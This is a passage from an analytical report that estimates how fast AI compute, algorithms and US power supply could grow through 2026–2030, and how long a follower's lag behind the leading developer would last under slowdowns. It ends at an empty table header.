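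### Capital spending through 2026

Nesov's forecast allows fast growth until 2028, so it is too early to test its main prediction. But there is already good evidence on whether spending is still rising at the necessary pace and where the money comes from. The figures below cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Quartz (2026) gives the first two years, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the companies' guidance for 2026 and a rough expectation for 2027.

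| Year | Capital spending | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $224 billion | |
| 2025 | $413 billion | 1.8x |
| 2026, guidance | $720 billion to $740 billion | 1.8x |
| 2027, Fitzgerald's expectation | about $1 trillion | 1.4x |

Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The $770 billion that Nesov's trend requires for one training system in 2030 is more than the four companies together plan to spend on everything in 2026.

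The figure for 2027 is the first hint of slower growth. Chip price-performance has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the amount of new compute bought grows about 2.6x a year when spending grows 1.8x, but only about 2x when spending grows 1.4x. Early forecasts have tended to be low, though. In January the four companies' guidance for 2026 totaled about $640 billion, and it rose by more than $80 billion within six months. So far the companies have said only that spending will rise substantially in 2027.

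The companies' own cash no longer covers their capital spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing only 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it had done so by late October. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google and Meta reached that point earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines had projected, which was early 2027 for Google and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. A European fine and the cost of building up inventory contributed to Google's $9.1 billion shortfall.

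If outside funding stopped, spending could still grow with cash flow. Spending growth of 23 percent a year and a 1.4x annual gain in price-performance would together raise compute about 1.7x a year, and a tenfold compute ratio would be worth a lead of 51 months. Compute growth would fall to 1.4x a year only if cash flow also stopped growing or shareholders demanded more of it back.

Outside funding has continued so far. The five companies raised $255 billion in debt and equity in a little over five months, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Google also stopped its share buybacks, on which it had been spending more than $60 billion a year. *AI“资本局* (董) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 against about $1 trillion of operating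 cash flow. The gap of roughly $200 billion is less than investors provided in the first half of 2026, so it looks manageable if they remain willing to invest.

The companies have also made commitments that would be hard to get out of. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the five, including leases that run for up to 30 years. Not all of this is for data centers, but commitments on this scale make an abrupt stop in 2027 less likely. They would also make a later stop more costly, since the companies would keep paying for capacity they no longer wanted.

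AI developers can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. About $35 billion of that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, guarantees most of the debt. The guaranteed debt in the largest group of loans pays 5.75 percent interest, while a smaller group without the guarantee pays 8.5 percent.

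Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This is convincing for projects of this size, especially since Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, but less so for a $140 billion system, which would cost almost three times as much. The arrangement also relies on suppliers' credit. Google guarantees part of the rent on the data centers in Anthropic's program, and its own free cash flow is now negative.

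Investors became more nervous in the autumn, after Epoch AI's analysis appeared. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) links a trillion-dollar fall in the Nasdaq 100 to fears about AI spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after its quarterly results, and Meta's shares fell about 10 percent, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing stock, as Google did in the second quarter. But Alphabet kept its spending guidance and Meta raised the bottom of its range, so the fall had not yet led either company to cut its planned spending.

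### The largest sites

The sites are close to Nesov's path for 2026. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the summer, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That matches Nesov's figure for the leading 2026 system. By November, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 1.5 million. Abilene, the site Nesov had in mind, was the third largest by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year.

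But Colossus 2 cost more than Nesov expected. Epoch AI puts the summer site at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nesov's figures for Abilene imply about $22,000. A fall from Nesov's $45,000 for 2024 to $32,000 means price-performance improved by only about 1.2x a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may include different costs, and it conflicts with Epoch AI's 1.49x for chips alone. If the 1.2x figure is right, spending has had to rise faster than Nesov assumed to keep compute on the same path, and growth after a spending limit would be slower than 1.4x.

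Building times have not been much of an obstacle yet. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had almost a gigawatt of capacity 16 months later. Epoch AI's argument about lead times implied that OpenAI's spending growth would fall below 2.2x a year, but Epoch's more recent estimate is 3x a year.

Two sites that Epoch AI compared in November provide a simple check on the basic rule. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, a ratio of 14. If compute grows 3.3x a year, the rule predicts a lead of 27 months. The actual lead was 26 or 27 months, since the largest American sites were about the size of Horinger in August and September 2024.

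Plans for 2028 are well below the trend. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million for that site at the end of 2028. Nesov's $140 billion system would have about 15 million. Growth from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 5.1 million in late 2028 would be about 1.8x a year, little more than half the recent factor. Epoch AI's short-range projections can be quite accurate, and an earlier one put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

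Developers still have some time to add to these plans, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and Colossus 2 took less. They can also train one model across several sites. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can keep growing for a while by taking over capacity from others. But Nesov has become more cautious about 2028. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that the five-gigawatt systems the old trend required by 2028 will arrive between 2029 and 2031.

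Published training runs can't settle the matter. The largest one Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, an eighth of what Nesov thinks a 2026 system can do. But developers disclose little about their newest models, and models trained on the 2026 systems may not come out until 2027 or 2028.

As of December 2026, there is no slowdown yet in companies' spending or finished sites, but there is one in their plans for 2027 and 2028. When the slowdown starts matters for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If growth drops from 3.55x to 1.4x at the end of 2028, the follower reaches the leader's present compute in 22 months, before the slowdown starts. If growth drops at the beginning of 2028, the follower needs 47 months.

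## OpenAI's compute forecast and the role of better algorithms

AI developers keep finding methods that get more out of the same compute. A follower using today's methods can match the leader's year-old model with less compute than the leader needed, so a lead in capability is shorter than a lead in compute. Better methods also reduce the effect of a slowdown in compute growth, but only if developers keep finding them at the same pace, and researchers disagree about whether they would. For a tenfold compute ratio, a severe slowdown lengthens the lead by about six months if that pace holds and by two and a half years if it doesn't.

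### The lag in effective compute

Effective compute is the product of compute and the gain from better algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If both sides use the same algorithms, R is also the ratio of their effective compute, and the basic rule becomes

**lag in months = 12 × ln R / (gC + gA)**

where gC is the growth rate of compute and gA is the growth rate of the gain from algorithms.

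If R = 10, compute grows 3.55x a year, as in Nesov's training systems, and algorithms improve 3.5x a year, the lag is 11 months. This is ln 10 (2.30) divided by the sum of the logarithmic growth rates, 1.27 for compute and 1.25 for algorithms. With hardware growth alone, the lag was 22 months. The next case assumes that compute growth falls to 1.4x a year because developers can't keep raising their spending.

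| Case | Compute growth | Algorithmic growth | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.55x | 3.5x | 11 |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 1.4x | 3.5x | 17 |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4x | 1.4x | 41 |

"In proportion" means that both growth rates fall by the same percentage, here 73 percent.

The measured lag again takes time to change. By the general rule, it lengthens by about four months a year if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and by about nine months a year if their progress slows in proportion. A year after the slowdown, the lag would be 15 months in the first case and 20 in the second, so telling the two cases apart that early would take a precise measurement.

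If the follower gets new methods late, its lag is longer than in the table. Without a slowdown, a six-month delay adds about three months to the lag, because algorithms account for half the growth in effective compute.

### Why algorithms might slow along with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue for the proportional case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

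METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most paid work.

Whitfill and colleagues' model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast A improves. In it, E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

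Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this fraction settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that λ × gE = β × gA. Algorithms then improve at a rate of

gA = (λ/β) × gE

so their growth rate is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. The adjustment takes some time. If λ is 1 and compute growth drops from 3.55x to 1.4x, the growth rate of algorithms makes half of its fall in about eight months.

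Now let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The horizon's growth rate is s × (gC + gA). If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, this becomes

gY = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. Since gY and g were both constant, s must have been constant too, so F was a power law. If F stays a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

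However, the steady growth of the time horizon doesn't show that algorithms depend on compute, because the horizon would also have grown steadily if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute. The proportionality comes from the second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues assume and acknowledge is contestable.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They compared different sizes of model within each of two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

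They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R-squared of 0.906). Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the amount of text relative to model size differed between them. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.454, which means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

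This is reasonable support for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It doesn't test the second, because the algorithms within each family never change.

The same slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in time horizons that the increase in training compute doesn't explain must come from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5x a year, the figure used in the example above, but their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

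| Algorithmic growth | Lag without a slowdown (months) | Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | Both slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 14 | 28 | 54 |
| 3.5x | 11 | 17 | 41 |
| 37x | 6 | 7 | 21 |

The proportional slowdown makes the lag 3.8 times as long at every rate in the table. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the lag doubles at the low end of the interval and barely changes at the high end.

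### The forecast for OpenAI

OpenAI is the developer with the most data on both compute and time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimated its past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays near its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

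| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. For example, models reach 80 percent reliability on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50 percent, so the slowdown delays the 80 percent milestone more.

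The delays may be even longer if compute has diminishing returns. In the test on Llama and Qwen, gains in time horizon leveled off slightly for the largest models. A curve that allows for this fits a little better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and raises the projected delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

A developer could reduce the effect of slower compute growth by moving compute from experiments to final training runs, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. At that value, doubling the share of compute used for final training runs would eventually raise effective compute by about 80 percent. In the proportional slowdown, that increase is worth about ten months of progress, but the developer could not keep doubling the share.

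### From one developer's delay to a gap between two

The four-year delay compares OpenAI with an imaginary OpenAI whose compute never slows. It is not a lead over anyone. The gap between two developers at a given milestone changes only by the difference between their delays:

**new gap = old gap + follower's delay − leader's delay**

Suppose that growth in both compute and algorithms drops to 1.4x on the same day for the leader and follower in the first example.

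| When the leader would have reached the milestone without a slowdown | Leader's delay (months) | Follower's delay (months) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months before growth slows | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| The day growth slows | 0 | 30 | 41 |
| 6 months after | 17 | 47 | 41 |

For milestones that the leader reaches after the slowdown, both developers' delays keep growing, but the difference between them stays at 30 months.

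Whitfill and colleagues' own results can be converted in the same way. If a follower's 50 percent time horizon always equaled OpenAI's 80 percent horizon, the slowdown would delay the follower by seven years in reaching one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability, compared with four years for OpenAI. The gap between them at that milestone would therefore grow by three years. This assumes that the follower's compute slows on the same schedule as OpenAI's, which is far from certain, since a smaller developer may still be able to raise its spending when the leader can't.

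The shape of F doesn't affect the gap, as long as more effective compute always gives a longer time horizon, because the follower reaches the leader's old time horizon when it reaches the leader's old level of effective compute. F is probably not a perfect power law. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to forecast when one developer will reach a milestone, but it affects the gap between two developers only indirectly, through the estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

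### Time horizons since the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues' model relies on steady growth in time horizons, but growth has sped up. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 but every 130.8 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is growth of about 10x a year, compared with 3.3x for a seven-month doubling time.

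By contrast, in February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that its turning point had already passed, in June 2025. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so the fit implied a ceiling of a few hours. Public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

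If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute growth would have had to rise from, say, 4x a year to about 15x to explain the faster doubling. Nothing in the data on chips, spending or data centers suggests such a rise. Epoch AI finds that capabilities began improving faster on several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that pass a check. So a new method seems to have sped up progress while compute grew at about the same pace as before.

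Some of that speed may be temporary. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so developers could scale it up much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can't grow faster than the total.

If the slope from Llama and Qwen still holds, a 3.6-month doubling time and compute growth of 3.55x a year imply that algorithms now improve about 46x a year. A tenfold compute ratio would then be worth about five months. If compute growth slowed to 1.4x a year, the same ratio would be worth seven months with algorithms improving at their current pace, or 20 months if their progress slowed in proportion.

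These lags are probably too short for AI work in general. METR's newest tests include tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

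OpenAI's figures for its own research give another comparison. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Drawing METR's kind of curve through these pairs of figures gives very different results at the two levels of reliability:

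| Reliability | Implied horizon in March | Implied horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubles in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the 80 percent horizon hardly changes. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 percent figures are far outside the range of the data. Still, those figures agree with Naam (2026), who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend greatly overstates AI's ability to do real research. Naam's estimate of OpenAI's 80 percent horizon works out to about 12 minutes, and he finds that it grew much more slowly than the METR trend predicts.

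Errors in the human completion times are a smaller worry. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the present pace.

### How much compute new methods need

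Whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace depends partly on how much compute researchers need to develop new ones. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments for each. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or on eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

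Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. This contradicts the proportional case. But published work leaves out failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often leaves compute-intensive testing at full scale to others.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) looks at the size of the gains and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Josephson estimates that methods that help mostly at large scale account for perhaps 99 percent of all gains so far. One such method is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which is worth 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale but much less in small models. On a small version of GPT-2, three methods that help at any scale together gave the same benefit as 3.5 times the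 compute. Josephson's team experimented only on a very small model, so the 99 percent figure relies mostly on their reading of earlier research.

The transformer appears in both studies and helps explain the disagreement. By Barnett's estimate, the original experiments took 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The transformer took little compute to invent but a lot to benefit from fully. If most important methods are like this, slower compute growth would hardly affect the number of inventions but would reduce how much developers gain from them, so algorithmic progress would slow, though not necessarily in full proportion.

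Barnett also finds that the compute used per innovation has grown 2.53x a year, faster than falling prices can explain. This may mean that useful ideas need ever larger experiments, or just that researchers use whatever compute they have. On this trend, a typical innovation would use about a thousand H100s in 2028. The largest site planned for that year should have about five million H100-equivalents. A leading developer could therefore run thousands of such experiments at once, and a follower with a tenth of its compute could still run hundreds. A shortage of good ideas or of people to test them could then matter as much as a shortage of chips.

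### Researchers, human and artificial

Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out researchers, but an appendix adds them. It uses an estimate that gives labor a weight of about 0.67 in algorithmic research at OpenAI and experimental compute about 0.33. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that including researchers makes little difference.

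Staff growth makes more difference in a severe slowdown. If compute growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year and staff growth continues, the same weights imply that algorithmic progress slows by about 42 percent instead of 73. The tenfold ratio is then worth a lag of 26 months, compared with 41 if algorithms slowed in proportion to compute. To keep algorithms improving at their full pace, and the lag at 17 months, research labor would have to grow about 2.5x a year instead of 1.6x. A company could hardly hire that fast for long, but AI systems now do part of the research.

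In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published ratings of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. Claude led about 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. Claude also produced the ratings, and the share of tasks led by AI doesn't translate directly into faster progress.

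For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

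This is the most direct evidence against a model in which compute is the only input to research, but it isn't conclusive. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4x when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms depend on experimental compute, which can grow faster than training compute.

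In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates what a doubling would require. If effective compute grows twice as fast but training compute does not, algorithms must improve two and a half to three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup. If labor and experiments matter equally, researchers must then get four to nine times as much done. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten. Giving labor more weight, as Whitfill and colleagues do, would lower the four-to-nine range to about three to five.

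Even an increase of three to five times in a year or so is more than the 2.5x annual growth needed to keep algorithms improving at the same pace. But the increase has to continue every year, and AI researchers also run on compute. If compute growth falls to 1.4x, the number of AI researchers a company can run also grows more slowly, unless each one needs less compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports fast growth in code and experiments but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

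For these reasons, algorithmic progress would probably slow when compute growth does, but by less than the proportional case assumes. A lag of around 26 months for a tenfold compute ratio seems a better central guess than 17 or 41 months, though all three figures are too high if the recent pace of algorithmic progress lasts.

Research done by AI can also lengthen a lead if only the leader benefits from it. Suppose secret methods make the leader's effective compute start to grow twice as fast, while the follower's grows at the old pace. A year later, the follower's current lag is still between 11 and 12 months, because it has only just reached the level at which the leader sped up, but its catch-up time is already 23 months. If the follower speeds up just as much at the same time, its current lag instead falls toward five and a half months.

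## US electricity supply: what happens when only the leader slows

A shortage of electricity might slow only the leader, whereas export controls slow the follower and a shortage of money could slow both. American power projects wait years for a grid connection, and voters in several states have just elected governors who promised to pause new data centers. China is adding power plants much faster than it can make AI chips to use them. If American compute grew more slowly than Chinese compute for long enough, China would catch up, but its measured lag could keep growing for the first two years or more.

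### Grid queues and local opposition

The American grid expands slowly, according to a Goldman Sachs report summarized in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026). Developers have applied to connect about 2,600 gigawatts (GW) of new power plants and storage, more than twice existing capacity, though many of these projects may never be built. The median time from application to operation is about five years. For comparison, the largest AI data centers use about 1 GW each.

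Data center demand is growing 19 percent a year while the grid is growing 2 percent, according to the insurance broker Howden, as reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). In response, large technology companies are turning to their own gas plants.

Local opposition is a separate obstacle. Goldman counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January, and linked 76 of them directly to such opposition. After the November elections, Thomas (2026) warned in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* of pauses in some of the largest markets. Techno 之王 (2026) cites a total of 158.6 GW for the states involved, including 88.4 GW in Texas, in *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击*. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the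 legislature passes protections for residents. The legislative session doesn't end until May 2027.

These totals overstate how much compute is at risk. Texas has requests for about 474 GW of new large loads, roughly five times its grid's peak load, and Techno 之王 considers most of them speculative. Thomas also says the elections don't mean the boom is over.

A pause would have little effect on compute before 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) finds that about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. It forecasts another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, most of which is not yet under construction.

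### China has power but lacks chips

China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the official figures in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That is an increase of about 410 GW, almost a third of total US capacity. Solar and wind made up roughly three quarters of the increase.

Electricity output grew much less than capacity. The average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours between January and October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Output from the country's larger producers grew 1.8 percent, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), which is consistent with the 10.9 percent growth in capacity and the fall in hours. Some of that fall comes from the growing share of solar and wind,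 so it overstates how much more the plants could run.

Even 1.8 percent of China's electricity output is about 23 GW of continuous power, far more than its new AI chips need. If Huawei's chips used three times as much power as H100s for the same computation, all the chips it is estimated to make in 2026 would still need less than 4 GW. The 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 would need 17 to 25 GW at the H100's power consumption, about as much as China's average power output grew in 2026.

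Building more power plants therefore can't do much to speed up China's compute growth now. Astral Codex Ten expects the chip shortage to last into the 2030s. If the shortage eases sooner, electricity is unlikely to hold China back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centers fragile because limits on grid capacity, permits and political support are tightening in the United States while China tries to close the gap.

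### How much power could slow American compute

A country's compute growth equals the growth in its power supply multiplied by the growth in computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by about 40 percent a year. It also finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3x a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.2x a year, close to the 3.3x annual growth in the record for compute at a single site.

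If AI's power supply stopped growing, compute would grow about 1.4x a year, and only if companies kept replacing working chips with more efficient ones. Techno 之王 considers a similar case, in which the United States completes the data centers under construction but starts no others. Total capacity rises from about 60 GW now to 120 to 150 GW around 2028, then levels off. After that, compute keeps growing about 2x a year. The 2x figure is the gap between the growth of training compute and the growth of training power, but Epoch AI attributes part of that gap to longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer, so 1.4x is more realistic.

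We can use SemiAnalysis's forecast to estimate less extreme cases. Suppose that half of today's 60 GW serves AI, that companies complete the 33.8 GW due in 2027, and that all new capacity goes to AI. American compute growth in 2028 then depends on how much of that year's 62.2 GW they finish. The last column assumes that the United States has eight times China's compute, that Chinese compute grows 2.5x a year, and that both countries' growth rates stay the same.

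| Share of 2028 additions completed | Growth in AI power | Growth in US compute | Years until China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.97x | 2.8x | never |
| Half | 1.49x | 2.1x | 11 |
| A quarter | 1.24x | 1.7x | 6 |
| None | 1x | 1.4x | 3.6 |

China would catch up within six years only if the United States lost most of its planned additions year after year. China would also need enough chips to grow its compute 2.5x a year, which strict export controls might prevent.

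Some analysts doubt that power will slow the United States much, including four researchers at Epoch AI who argued in a December 2025 newsletter that it is less of a bottleneck than people think. One reason to agree is that electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 costs about $1,200 a year, while Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent to build. If the equipment lasts five years, doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by only about a sixth, so companies can afford expensive power from their own gas plants. This argument applies better to grid queues than to moratoriums, because paying more for power doesn't help a company if a governor won't issue permits.

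Companies can also build where power is easier to get. Carnegie notes that the Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, an option that Techno 之王's scenario leaves out. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Efficiency may improve faster for running models than for training them. Techno 之王 cites a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which Nvidia's Rubin racks produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an earlier Blackwell system.

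Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, makes the opposite case. Horton starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. If they kept growing tenfold every five years, they would reach 500 GW in 2035 and need more electricity than the whole country buys now. That is a good reason to doubt that the trend can last until 2035, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add more data center capacity in 2028 alone than the 50 GW total in Horton's projection for 2030.

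Forecasts for the 2030s imply slower growth. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports BloombergNEF's estimate of 194 GW for US data centers in 2035. Reaching that from about 60 GW now would take growth of only 14 percent a year, which would support compute growth of about 1.6x a year, or somewhat more for AI because its share of the total is rising. But the estimate was 83 percent higher than the one BloombergNEF had made seven months earlier, so its next one could be quite different.

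### A lag that widens and then closes

In this example, the leader has 8 units of compute and the follower has 1. The leader's compute has been growing 4x a year, but from today it grows only 1.5x a year, about the rate the United States could sustain if its power supply for AI grew 7 percent a year. The follower's compute grows 2.5x a year. On the day of the slowdown, the current lag is 12 × ln 8 / ln 4, or 18 months.

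At first the follower is crossing levels that the leader passed at 4x a year. The general rule gives

dB/dt = 1 − ln 2.5 / ln 4 = 1 − 0.916/1.386 = 0.34 years per year

so the lag grows by about four months a year. This continues until the follower has 8 units, the leader's level on the day it slowed. The follower needs ln 8 / ln 2.5 = 2.27 years to get there, and by then the lag is 27 months.

From that point the follower is crossing levels that the leader passed at only 1.5x a year:

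dB/dt = 1 − ln 2.5 / ln 1.5 = 1 − 0.916/0.405 = −1.26 years per year

The lag now shrinks by 15 months a year and reaches zero after another 1.8 years.

| Years after the slowdown | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Ratio | Current lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
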